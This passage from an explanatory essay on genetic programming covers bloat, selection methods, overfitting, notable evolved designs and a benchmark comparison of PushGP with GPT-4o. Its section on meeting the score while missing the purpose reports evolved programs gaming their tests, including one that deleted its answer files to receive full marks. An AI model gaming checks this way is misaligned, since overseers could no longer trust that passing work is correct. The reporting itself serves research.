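The 99.7% figure comes from enormous trees and is not an estimate for programs in general. In the smallest tree, 7.5% of the nodes could affect the answer on at least one test case, compared with 0.03% in the least sensitive tree. Langdon also disturbed values during a run, whereas mutation alters the code itself. The trees used whole-number arithmetic, which is exact, so the result does not depend on rounding. *Dissipative Polynomials* (Langdon, Petke and Clark, 2021) reports the same pattern in formulas with decimal numbers, where even many test cases typically failed to reveal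 changes deep in the formula.

A change near the output is therefore likely to do damage, while one far below it is likely to have no effect. Selection needs changes that alter the score without breaking the program. Langdon suggests limiting the depth of changes or testing programs closer to where the changes occur. He also suggests giving programs a sponge-like structure, with much of the code near a surface where tests can reach it.

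### Bloat

Programs in GP tend to grow without getting better, which researchers call bloat. In Langdon's Fibonacci experiment, for example, the smallest tree he evolved was 70 times larger than necessary. With the operations he supplied, an 11-node tree can solve the problem by adding the previous two answers, with suitable defaults for the first two cases. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran GP on a polynomial for up to a million generations and obtained programs with almost 400 million instructions.

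*Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) summarises a prominent theory that useless code protects useful code. Suppose a program needs all 10 of its nodes. A random edit to one node is certain to change one it needs. If the program also has 90 useless nodes, the chance falls to 10%, so more of its children score as well as it did. Selection then favours long programs even though the extra code adds nothing to their answers.

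Experiments offer some support. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes runs in which trees grew larger under a high mutation rate than under a low one, and presents this as a sign that mutation was more destructive than crossover. Deep nesting can have a similar protective effect. According to *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), large trees can lose information completely, so whole branches return the same value whatever their leaves contain.

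Bloat wastes computing time, and the surplus code can also make programs perform worse on new inputs. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, repeatedly removed pieces of finished programs, keeping each removal that left the results on the training cases unchanged. The shorter programs were significantly more likely to work on cases not used in training. Most systems also limit program size or depth during the run, which controls the growth but doesn't remove its cause.

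### Loops, recursion and memory

A loop repeats a block of code, recursion lets a program call itself, and memory lets it keep results for later. Most useful software needs at least one of these, and all of them are hard to evolve.

One practical reason is that a random loop may never end, and no general method can determine in advance whether a program will stop. GP systems therefore cap the number of steps, which also cuts off slow programs that would have given the right answer.

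The larger difficulty is that several parts must be right together. The averaging program needs a starting value, a loop, an addition inside the loop and a division after it. Without the final division, it returns 15 for the list 2, 4, 9, an error of 10. If programs are scored by the size of their error, this almost finished program scores worse than one that always returns zero, which has an error of only 5.

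Sobania and colleagues found that results across the field tended to be worse on problems that needed iteration or recursion, or that had several subproblems. Even a simple case can take a lot of searching. In Langdon's Fibonacci experiments, 1.3% of runs with a population of 2,000 programs found a solution within 50 generations, compared with about 47% of runs with 50,000 programs. This was an easy form of recursion, because the supplied function looked up answers from earlier test cases and could never run forever.

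Woodward and Bai (2009), in *Why evolution is not a good paradigm for program induction*, argue that such failures come from the method itself. They accept that evolution works well in nature, where genetic code passes on information reliably and crossover explores combinations effectively, but deny that this carries over to programs with iteration and memory. They argue that computer code is less robust than genetic code, and that crossover moves pieces of code without their context. They conclude that evolution cannot move through the space of possible programs using operators that rearrange syntax.

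Woodward and Bai also reviewed the literature and found that evolved programs contained "at most two nested loops", which they took as evidence of a "glass ceiling". A nested loop is a loop inside another loop. Simple sorting methods need two, and the usual method for multiplying two tables of numbers needs three. Yampolskiy (2018) quotes this finding in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, so both papers report the same review.

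The finding describes the programs researchers had evolved by 2009 and does not prove that evolution can go no further. Woodward and Bai also found that only a small fraction of GP papers dealt with programs with iteration and memory. The limit may therefore be partly due to how few people had tried, although the difficulty of the task is an obvious reason not to try.

### Replies to the critique

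Experiments have cast doubt on the claim that code is fragile. In *Software mutational robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2013) made random changes to existing software, measured what fraction left its behaviour on the tests unchanged, and reported "surprising robustness". In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon (2024) mutated VIPS, an image-processing program written in C, and found that more than 53% of the mutants compiled and produced identical output.

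A mutant that passes the tests may still have damage that they miss. A program that survives changes also does not necessarily improve through them. In VIPS, almost all changes more than 30 nested functions deep had no external effect, even when the changed code ran and altered data. Langdon infers that deeply nested code will be hard to work on with automatic methods that rely on tests. So code may be hard to evolve, as Woodward and Bai argued, but for a different reason than the one they gave.

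Changes with no immediate effect can still help later. Turning x² into x² + 0 doesn't change its value, but replacing the 0 with x then gives x² + x. A population can spread out through such neutral changes until it reaches programs that are one change away from an improvement. Schulte and colleagues note that biologists regard this kind of robustness as an important aid to evolution. Inactive nodes in Cartesian GP may help in the same way, since changes can build up in them without affecting the output until a new connection brings them into use. Neutral changes only help if the search keeps programs that are no better than their parents, and if some of these changes lead to programs that are easier to improve.

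In principle, modularity helps more, because splitting a problem into parts makes the search far shorter, as it did for Friedberg's machine. But this requires each part to have its own tests, which usually means that someone has already divided up the problem.

*Knowledge-Driven Program Synthesis via Adaptive Replacement Mutation and Auto-constructed Subprogram Archives* (2022) tried this with Push. The system first solved smaller problems, stored pieces of the solutions in an archive and used them in mutations on a larger problem. It learned faster than ordinary PushGP and had significantly lower error on the training cases. It also solved the problems in more of its 25 runs, but that difference was not statistically significant. An archive of subprograms written by people did about as well.

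Better operators have brought clearer gains. UMAD doubled the success rate on the task of averaging a list, and researchers who use Push have largely adopted it. But in the same experiments, only 2 of 100 runs with UMAD solved the number-printing task, which needs just one loop.

Language models answer the complaint about context more directly, because they can propose changes that take the surrounding code into account.

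### Schema theory and the no-free-lunch theorems

A schema is a pattern with gaps. In (+ (* x x) #), the # can stand for any branch, so the pattern covers x² + 1, x² + x and many other programs. John Holland developed schema theory in the 1970s for fixed-length strings, and later researchers extended it to trees.

Its central result is a lower bound on the expected number of programs in the next generation that contain a given pattern. Suppose *m* programs contain it now, their average fitness is *f*, the whole population's average is *F*, and crossover and mutation destroy the pattern with probability *d*. If higher fitness is better and programs reproduce in proportion to it, the bound is *m* × (*f*/*F*) × (1 − *d*).

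If 10 programs contain a pattern and score 50% above average, but changes destroy the pattern 40% of the time, the expected number of programs containing it in the next generation is at least 10 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 9. If changes destroy it only 20% of the time, that minimum rises to 12. A good pattern spreads reliably only if it also tends to survive these changes, which favours short patterns.

The theorem's predictions cover only the next generation. It does not show that good patterns will combine into a correct program, or that a run will ever find one. *An Overview of Schema Theory* (2014) describes experiments in which Poli and Langdon recorded every pattern in a GP population. Changes often destroyed patterns early in a run, and the rate of destruction varied greatly from one generation to the next. Poli and Langdon suggested that it might be more useful to follow pieces of code that do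 the same thing, even if they are written differently.

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems for search methods, which show that no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are three candidate programs and each either passes or fails, which makes eight possible cases. Whatever order a method tries them in, it finds a passing program on the first try in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one. In the remaining case, all three programs fail. Evolution therefore has no advantage here over random guessing.

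The theorems leave open whether GP is better than guessing at real programming, because they count every case equally, including impossible ones. Suppose two of the three programs are x + 1 and 1 + x. They always pass or fail together, so four of the eight cases cannot occur. If x + 1 has failed, a method that tries the third program next does better than one that tries 1 + x.

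## How programs are scored and selected

GP can beat random guessing only if the scores of the programs it has tried help it find better ones. That depends on how the fitness function scores partly correct programs and how the system uses those scores to choose parents.

### Credit for partly right programs

Since a pass-or-fail score would rate nearly all early programs the same, the fitness function has to give partial credit.

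Helmuth and Kelly (2021), in *PSB2*, a benchmark of 25 small programming tasks, recommend a standard way of giving it. The error on a test case depends on the type of output:

- **Number.** The difference from the correct number.
- **Text.** The smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to get the correct text. Returning "Fizz" instead of "Buzz" is an error of 2.
- **List of whole numbers.** The differences between matching items, plus 1,000 for each missing or surplus item.
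- **True or false.** 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

These rules involve judgement. If the correct list is [1, 2, 3], a program that returns [901, 2, 3] has an error of 900 and scores better than a program that returns [1, 2], which has an error of 1,000. Many programmers would say the second program is closer to correct.

All four rules measure how close a program's output is to the correct output, which can be a poor guide to how close the program is to a correct one. In one PSB2 task, the program must find the largest number that divides two given numbers. The answer is 1 for about 61% of random pairs, so a program that always returns 1 passes most random test cases without dividing anything. The usual correct method repeatedly replaces the larger number with a remainder, and one faulty step can make it wrong for almost all pairs. That faulty version would score much worse than the program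 that always returns 1, even though it is a better starting point.

Other software tasks give almost no credit for partial progress. Code that decrypts a message returns gibberish until every step is right, and a login check can only accept or refuse. Sobania and colleagues suggest also scoring progress towards a solution, such as the subproblems a program has solved. But somebody must first divide the problem into subproblems, as with modularity.

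### Selecting on total error

The usual fitness function is the total error over all the test cases. In tournament selection, the system draws a few programs at random, and the one with the lowest total error becomes a parent. The system repeats this draw for each parent it needs.

Larger tournaments favor high-scoring programs more strongly. In a tournament of seven, the winner comes from the worse half of the population only if all seven programs do, which happens with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. The best tenth of the population supplies 52% of the parents.

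A total doesn't show where the errors are. Here are four programs with their errors on four test cases, and the chance that each becomes a parent under two methods:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total | Tournament of two | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 7/16 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
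| D | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 27 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

(The tournament may draw the same program twice, and a coin toss settles ties.)

B has the lowest total and wins every tournament it enters, although it gets no test case right. D is the only program that solves case 4, but it wins only if the system draws it twice.

### Lexicase selection

Lee Spector introduced lexicase selection in 2012. It never adds the errors up. To choose one parent, the system does the following:

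1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the test cases into a random order.
2. Take the first test case and find the lowest error that any program in the pool has on it.
3. Remove every program with a higher error on that case.
4. If one program remains, make it the parent. If several remain, go back to step 2 with the next test case. If there are no more cases, choose one of the remaining programs at random.

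The system shuffles the cases again for each parent, so different strengths count each time.

In the example, each case has a 1/4 chance of coming first. Case 1 leaves only A, case 3 leaves only C and case 4 leaves only D. Case 2 leaves both A and C, which tie on case 4, so A wins if case 1 comes before case 3 and C wins otherwise. A and C therefore each have a 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 chance of being selected, and D has a 1/4 chance. B is not the best on any case, so the first filter always removes it.

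Four test cases can be ordered in 24 ways, and 200 can be ordered in about 8 × 10³⁷⁴ ways. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes calculating each program's exact chance of being selected as NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large example. Choosing a parent is still easy, because the system needs only one order for each choice.

Excluding B would be a mistake if being off by 3 were good enough. This problem is common when GP fits formulas to measurements, because errors are decimal numbers and exact ties are rare. The first case would then usually determine which program is selected. A variant called epsilon-lexicase therefore keeps every program whose error is within a small margin of the best.

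### Why specialists help

A, C and D are specialists, which do very well on some cases and badly on others. Such a program may contain code that a full solution needs. The averaging program without its final division, for example, can have a high total error but is exactly right on lists with one item. Lexicase selection can choose it when a one-item list comes up early, and a later mutation may then add the division.

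*Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019) describes a run in which 45 different correct programs appeared in the same generation. All 45 had the same parent, which was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error. The grandparent had nearly the worst total error of all.

One run could be due to chance, so they ran an experiment on eight programming tasks. Before each round of selection, they removed the programs with the worst totals, keeping between 10% and 100% of the population. On all eight tasks, lexicase selection found fewer solutions as they removed more programs. Tournament selection showed no significant trend on any task, since it rarely chose the programs with the worst totals.

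Lexicase selection did not choose such programs very often either. Only 7.9% of its parents came from the worse half by total error, compared with 3.3% under tournament selection. (Ties made the second figure higher than the theoretical 0.8%.)

Removing programs also made the population less varied on most of the tasks, which could have caused the decline by itself. But on the list-averaging task, removing the worst programs made the population more varied, and lexicase selection still found fewer solutions. This is evidence that reduced variety isn't the whole explanation.

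### Running each program on fewer cases

Most of the computing time in GP goes into running programs. Down-sampling reduces it by testing programs on only a random subset of the test cases in each generation. With 1,000 programs and 200 test cases, a budget of 60 million program runs lasts 300 generations. Using 10 cases per generation extends this to almost 6,000, since some runs are still needed to check promising programs on all 200 cases.

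*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on six tasks with this budget. The table shows how many of 50 runs found a program that also passed 1,000 unseen cases. Each tournament had 30 programs, the size that worked best of those tried.

| Task | Tournament, all cases | Tournament, random 10 | Lexicase, all cases | Lexicase, random 10 | Lexicase, chosen 10 |
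|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the odd numbers in a list | 1 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 49 |
| FizzBuzz | 0 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 45 |
| Compute a fuel cost | 0 | 28 | 22 | 40 | 41 |
| Label a number small or large | 11 | 37 | 16 | 42 | 38 |
| Find the middle character | 4 | 17 | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| Compute a Scrabble score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Lexicase selection beat tournament selection on every task when both used all the test cases, with 71 successes against 16. But tournament selection with 10 random cases had 118 successes, so on these tasks, testing on fewer cases helped more than switching to lexicase selection. Doing both gave 154 successes.

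Random sampling can leave out a whole category of test cases. *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) points out that programs specialising in that category may then die out within a generation. The last column of the table shows a remedy, informed down-sampling. The system runs 1% of the population on every case and looks for cases solved by different sets of programs. If the same programs solve two cases, the second adds little, so the sample leaves it out. With lexicase selection, this raised the number of successes on counting odd numbers from 10 to 49.

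Why testing programs less thoroughly should help was unclear. Helmuth and Spector (2021), in *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, tested three explanations and found evidence against each:

- **More generations.** Larger populations did about as well as longer runs.
- **Changing conditions.** They tried changing the cases for every parent, so that all the cases had some influence in each generation. The results went against the idea that programs benefit from facing different cases in different generations.
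- **Less overfitting.** Better performance on unseen cases did not account for the gain.

They concluded that sampling helps mainly because the search can examine more programs with the same amount of computation. On 12 tasks, the average number of successes in 100 runs rose from 64.5 to between 76 and 80 when the sample was 2% to 25% of the cases. At 1%, which left only one or two cases on most tasks, so many wrong programs passed that checking them could take up most of the running time.

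Hernandez and colleagues report that standard lexicase selection solved 13 of the 25 PSB2 tasks and the down-sampled form solved 17. A task counts as solved if any run succeeds, and Helmuth and Kelly write that only a small number of runs solved the four extra tasks, so the gain is smaller than it looks.

Lexicase selection may have less of an advantage outside programming tasks. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, fitted formulas to data and found that, with down-sampling, tournament selection did about as well as epsilon-lexicase and ran much faster.

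### Overfitting to the test cases

A program overfits when it passes the test cases it evolved on but fails on others. In the extreme case, it could store the correct answers and look them up. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of the search. PSB2 recommends 200 training cases to guide the search and 2,000 unseen cases to test the result. A run succeeds only if its program passes all 2,200.

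How often programs that pass the training cases also pass unseen ones depends on the task. Helmuth and Kelly report that every program that passed the training cases for the fuel-cost task also passed the unseen ones. The proportion was 67% for finding the largest common divisor and 74% for checking the length of a tweet. Two programs passed the training cases for calculating how far a bouncing ball travels, but both failed on the unseen ones. In *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (2022), standard genetic programming solved 65 of 200 list-processing tasks on the training cases, and 57 of those solutions also passed 100 new cases.

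Yes-or-no tasks are especially prone to overfitting because a program can easily be right for the wrong reason. A program that answers at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten yes-or-no test cases, so a run that examines 300,000 such programs would find almost 300 that pass. Using 200 cases rules out pure luck, but selection can still build up a set of accidental rules that fit them. For this reason, PSB2 includes only one yes-or-no task.

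Shorter programs tend to do better on unseen cases partly because there are fewer of them. Suppose a wrong program has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all the training cases. Only 2.8 million of the tree programs counted earlier have five operations, so probably none of those would pass by accident. Of the 3.6 × 10¹³ programs with ten operations, about 36,000 would. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) found a similar pattern on 18 tasks. Of the programs that passed the training cases, 79.9% also passed the unseen ones. The figure was 84.3% for the final simplified program from each run, and 100% for runs that reached the smallest size found for the task.

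Down-sampling can also help with noisy data. In most of Geiger and colleagues' experiments on such data, it narrowed the gap between performance on training cases and on unseen cases, even with a tenth as many evaluations. This does not contradict Helmuth and Spector, whose programming tasks had exact answers and so no noise to learn.

More training cases also help, but somebody has to supply the correct answers. Tests that check a relation between two outputs do not need those answers. For example, a program that finds the smallest item in a list should return the same item after the list is shuffled. When few cases have known answers, *MTGP* (2023) adds tests of this kind to bring the total to 200.

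Testing on unseen cases also has limits. A program that passes 2,000 random cases probably fails on fewer than 0.15% of similar inputs, but it could still fail on a rare input that nobody thought to test, such as an empty list or a leap day.

### Meeting the score and missing the purpose

Sometimes the tests measure the wrong thing, and adding more of the same kind won't help. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this.

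Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran GenProg, which repairs existing programs by evolution, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. More tests of the same kind, even unseen ones, would not have caught the fault. Tests that check too little also lead to incorrect patches in other work on program repair.

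In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they plainly did not work. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when a file was missing.

In the third case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and movements of simulated creatures together, scoring them on average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

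These accounts cannot show how often such failures happen, because Lehman and colleagues chose the most interesting from 90 submissions. But they think a mismatch between the score and what the programmer intended is probably the most common surprise in the field. It happens without any cunning on the program's part, because selection favours whatever scores well and an empty list is much easier to produce than a sorted one.

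### The specification objection

Researchers could correct each of those scores after seeing the result. The objection is that nobody could foresee all the loopholes for large software, and that a complete fitness function, like the logical formulas of deductive synthesis, might be as hard to write as the software itself.

Tests for an operating system would have to cover what happens when two programs write to the same file, when the disk is full, when the power fails halfway through saving, and in thousands of other situations and their combinations. People would have to judge some qualities, such as whether the menus make sense. A run with 1,000 programs in each of 300 generations would need 300,000 of these judgments.

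*SpecFirst* (2026) uses a benchmark in which an AI system must rebuild 200 existing programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. Even the benchmark's 248,853 tests exercise only 79.7% of the lines of code on average. The AI system can also run the original program to see how it handles any input. Similarly, the correct outputs in PSB2 come from solutions that people had already written, but new software has no existing program to supply them.

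Human programmers can produce software without a complete specification, as they did with today's operating systems, but they don't rely on tests alone.

Sobania and colleagues note that a request for an "average" could mean the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. For the numbers 2 and 8, these are 5, 4 and 3.2. A single test case or a question to the user would settle which one is wanted.

Programmers also know what software is for. A programmer asked to sort a list knows, without a test, that the result should still contain the original numbers. Programmers can read their code and work out whether it handles untested inputs. After release, users complain about what is wrong, and the specification improves along with the program.

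Standard GP has none of this knowledge. The reply therefore shows that software doesn't need a complete specification, but GP needs a more complete one than a person does. Hernandez and colleagues found some evidence that the missing knowledge helps. When they cut the training cases from 200 to 50, GP solved fewer tasks, but the language model GPT-4o solved no fewer when it had a description in words alongside the examples.

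People can add their knowledge to the fitness function one correction at a time, but this may take more time than they are willing to spend. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The first result put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

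The objection is weakest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Likewise, timing a new version of a program shows whether it is faster, provided that other tests establish that it still gives the right answers. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs, depends on automatic evaluators for this reason. An operating system as a whole has no such check, though some of its parts do.

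## What genetic programming has produced from scratch

GP has had its best results with engineering designs that are easy to check because a simulator can calculate how well they work. Starting from random populations, it has produced electrical circuits, lenses, a spacecraft antenna and formulas that fit measurements, but very little general software.

### Circuits, lenses and controllers

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that Koza considers as good as human work. They include quantum algorithms, game-playing programs and rules for classifying proteins. In 31 cases, genetic programming either did the job of an existing patented invention or produced something new enough to patent.

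One of the patented inventions is a lowpass filter, a circuit that lets slow electrical vibrations through and blocks fast ones. Koza's team did not evolve the circuit directly. Each program in the population was a set of building instructions, and the computer scored it in three steps:

1. Start with a very simple circuit, often a single wire.
2. Follow the instructions, which add parts such as capacitors and inductors and connect them in series or in parallel.
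3. Simulate the finished circuit and measure how far its behaviour is from what the user wants.

The best circuit in the random starting population had one useful part, a capacitor that diverted some of the high-frequency signal. It was a poor filter, but it scored better than a circuit that did nothing, so selection could build on it. The best circuit of the run was a chain of seven capacitors and seven inductors, the design that George Campbell patented in 1917.

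The lenses improved in the same way. For an eyepiece patented in 1940, the best random design was a single piece of glass that roughly focused the light, and the run ended with a system of four lenses. The list-averaging program could not improve gradually, because computing the sum scored badly until the final division was added.

Most of the evolved designs differed from the patented ones. Koza compares six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 with six patented lens systems. In each group, only one evolved design infringed the corresponding patent. The other ten met the same requirements with a different arrangement or a different principle. Koza's explanation is that a patent describes one of many solutions, and GP is not biased toward the one a person found.

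Still, people chose these targets, and the patents showed that a solution existed. Koza, Martin Keane and Matthew Streeter went further with controllers, which are devices that keep a machine on target, as a thermostat does with temperature. They used GP to find better rules for tuning the standard type, as well as new types that outperformed it, and received a US patent for both in 2005.

Koza stresses how little expertise the work required. For lenses, the main building block was an instruction that adds a surface with a given curvature, material and distance from the previous one, which is how optical designers already write down a lens. His team used no optical theory to choose it, but the simulator that scored the lenses contained the laws of optics. For most of the 76 results, simulation took up most of the computing time.

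The runs for the six recent circuits took 80 hours on a machine with 1,000 Pentium II processors, which is about 10¹⁷ processor cycles. The run that produced the new controllers took 28.8 days, about nine times as long. Koza expected faster computers to produce more results like these.

### How "human-competitive" is judged

A result counts as human-competitive if it meets any one of eight criteria:

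- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or qualifies for a patent itself.
- It equals or beats a result that a scientific journal once accepted as new.
- It equals or beats an entry in a database that a recognised panel of experts maintains.
- It deserves publication as new science, even though a machine produced it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a problem that people have solved better and better over time.
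- It equals or beats something that its field considered an achievement when it was first discovered.
- It solves a problem that is indisputably difficult.
- It wins a regulated contest against people or human-written programs, or at least holds its own.

Some of these criteria are much easier to meet than others. Matching Campbell's filter in 1996 counts, although engineers had known the design for 79 years. Koza's list also includes a program for simulated football that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs.

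Since 2004, judges have awarded annual prizes, known as the Humies, for human-competitive results. According to SIGEVO, a professional society for evolutionary computation, Koza sponsors the prizes, which total $10,000 a year. He notes that 31 of the 76 results he counts received recognition there. However, the Humies Awards website lists two of these, Brian Lam's work on image textures and Lukas Sekanina's on image filters, as "Merit (Not Human-Competitive)". Koza's group produced 28 of the 76 results by 2002, and several more after that. The total is therefore a generous count by an interested party, though the circuits and controllers in it are real and anyone can test them.

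### The NASA antenna

NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission on 22 March 2006. In *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) describe how they used evolution to design the antennas. The building instructions added one straight piece of wire at a time, at a chosen length and angle, much as a draftsman would draw an antenna. A simulator then calculated how well the antenna would work.

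The team built the best antennas from two versions of the search, and Hornby and colleagues report that both outperformed the one the mission's contractor had designed by hand. During testing, the planned orbit changed, which changed the antenna requirements. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the search needed only minimal changes to meet them. The team adjusted the fitness function and evolved new designs.

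Only one of the two versions used genetic programming, evolving tree-shaped programs for building the antenna, while the other evolved a list of numbers describing it. Both beat the contractor's design, so the result is better evidence for evolutionary search with a good simulator than for evolving programs in particular.

### Formulas and learning methods

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Koza and Poli's small run, which found x² + x + 1, was an example. The task suits GP because formulas need no loops, can be useful even when slightly wrong, and are often readable. Koza's list includes equations for how plants on a floodplain slow the flow of water.

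The best-known example on the list is Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson's *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009). They recorded the movements of springs and pendulums and searched for quantities that stayed constant, such as energy. Because trivial formulas such as x − x are also constant, they required each formula to predict how the measured quantities changed in relation to one another. The search found formulas that physicists could recognise as known laws, but people had to work out what the formulas meant.

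Esteban Real, Chen Liang and colleagues at Google tried something closer to programming in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They evolved machine-learning methods from basic mathematical operations, and the search rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them. But the researchers had divided every program by hand into three parts, for setting up the model, making predictions and learning from mistakes. They also supplied operations on whole tables of numbers and the loop that ran the program over the training examples. Evolution only had to fill in short sequences of instructions without loops, so the experiment avoided one of GP's main difficulties.

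### From designs to software

Michael O'Neill and Lee Spector, two leading GP researchers, argued in *Automatic Programming: The Open Issue?* (2020) that most of the field's success had not come from automatic programming, and urged colleagues to return to that goal. Koza's list supports their judgement, since it consists mostly of designs, formulas and strategies for narrow tasks. In a 2008 paper, *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming*, Koza also limited his claim of routine success to "problems of automated design".

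*AI Programmer* (2017) describes an early attempt to evolve ordinary programs and gives an idea of the difficulty. Kory Becker, the hobbyist whom Hackaday credited with bringing the Singularity a step closer, wrote it with Justin Gottschlich. Their system wrote programs in a minimal language, with instructions such as adding 1 to a number or printing the character with that number. The fitness function gave each printed character credit for being close to the right one in the computer's numbering, so "gi" scored almost as well as "hi". Even with this partial credit, the system took 5,700 generations to find a program that printed "hi". The user also had to put the word "hi" into the fitness function, so the search could produce only text the user already had.

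### Two benchmarks of small programs

In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Spector published PSB1, the first Program Synthesis Benchmark, to give GP researchers a common set of tasks. It has 29 tasks meant for beginners. PSB2, from 2021, adds 25 somewhat harder ones from programming contests and university courses. Each task has a description in words and many input-output examples, including unusual cases such as empty inputs.

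In one PSB2 task, the program receives a line of text and must reverse every word of five or more letters. For "eat another lemon", the correct output is "eat rehtona nomel". A Python programmer could write it like this:

```
def spin_words(text):
    words = text.split(" ")
    return " ".join(w[::-1] if len(w) >= 5 else w for w in words)
```

The program has to separate the words, measure each one, reverse only the long ones and join them all again. A program that returns the text unchanged does none of this, but its output is correct whenever all the words are short.

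According to the survey by Sobania and colleagues, GP systems had solved 26 of the 29 PSB1 tasks by 2021, where a task counts as solved if at least one run succeeded. The figure combines results from all the surveyed papers, and no single system solved that many.

### PushGP against GPT-4o

Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP, a system that evolves programs in Push, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on all 25 tasks of PSB2. PushGP received 200 examples for each task, while GPT-4o received the same examples, a written description of the task, or both. Each method had 100 attempts at each task. As is usual for PSB2, a program also had to pass unseen examples to count as a solution.

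An attempt by PushGP was very different from one by GPT-4o. A PushGP run could test 1.2 million programs, with a population of 1,000 and up to 1,200 generations. It used the mutation operator UMAD and down-sampled lexicase selection, the best settings known for these benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote one Python function and could not test or correct it, but training it had already taken vastly more computation than a GP run uses. Hernandez and colleagues did not try to equalise the total computation.

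The table shows the number of successes in 100 attempts.

| Task | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FizzBuzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Apply a substitution cipher | 77 | 29 | 100 | 97 |
| Find the middle character | 75 | 9 | 100 | 99 |
| Compute a fuel cost | 56 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Check the length of a tweet | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Find two numbers with a given sum | 19 | 49 | 100 | 99 |
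| Add up digits that match the next digit | 18 | 4 | 69 | 91 |
| Make an amount with the fewest coins | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Find the largest common divisor | 14 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Calculate the depth of snow over time | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluate a true-or-false expression | 6 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Calculate how far a bouncing ball travels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate the odds in a dice game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
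| Find where a running total turns negative | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Turn "two-words" into "twoWords" | 1 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Cut a list into parts with similar sums | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find every position of one text in another | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse words of five or more letters | 0 | 52 | 100 | 100 |
| Square each digit of a number | 0 | 70 | 99 | 100 |
| Score a guess in Mastermind | 0 | 38 | 0 | 80 |
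| Score a game of bowling | 0 | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Add up a shopping list with discounts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| Compute a card-number checksum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| List items that no later item exceeds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the distance between two points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tasks solved** | **17** | **15** | **13** | **18** |
| **Successes in 2,500 attempts** | **442** | **571** | **1,094** | **1,349** |

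The systems look about equal in the number of tasks solved. PushGP solved 17, and GPT-4o solved 15, 13 or 18, depending on the prompt. Five of PushGP's tasks were ones GPT-4o did not solve with any prompt, so PushGP and GPT-4o with both kinds of information together solved 23. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and recommend trying PushGP where GPT-4o fails.

GPT-4o compares much better with PushGP on success rate than on number of tasks solved. With a description alone, it solved four fewer tasks, but 44% of its attempts succeeded, compared with 18% for PushGP. PushGP solved 17 tasks, four of them in only one run each. On two of those four, GPT-4o succeeded every time it had a description.

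Counting such tasks as solved also makes the total depend partly on luck. If a system has a 1% chance of success per run, 100 runs produce at least one success only 63% of the time. Earlier PushGP runs by Helmuth and Spector also solved 17 of these tasks, but not the same 17. Those runs solved squaring digits but did not solve cutting a list.

When both systems had only examples, PushGP did significantly better on seven tasks and GPT-4o on eight. GPT-4o did well on familiar exercises such as FizzBuzz and the largest common divisor, probably because its training data included them. On the less familiar fuel-cost rule, PushGP succeeded 56 times and GPT-4o twice. This is the experiment's best evidence for GP, because a search guided by tests does not need prior training on the task.

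### Earlier comparisons with Copilot

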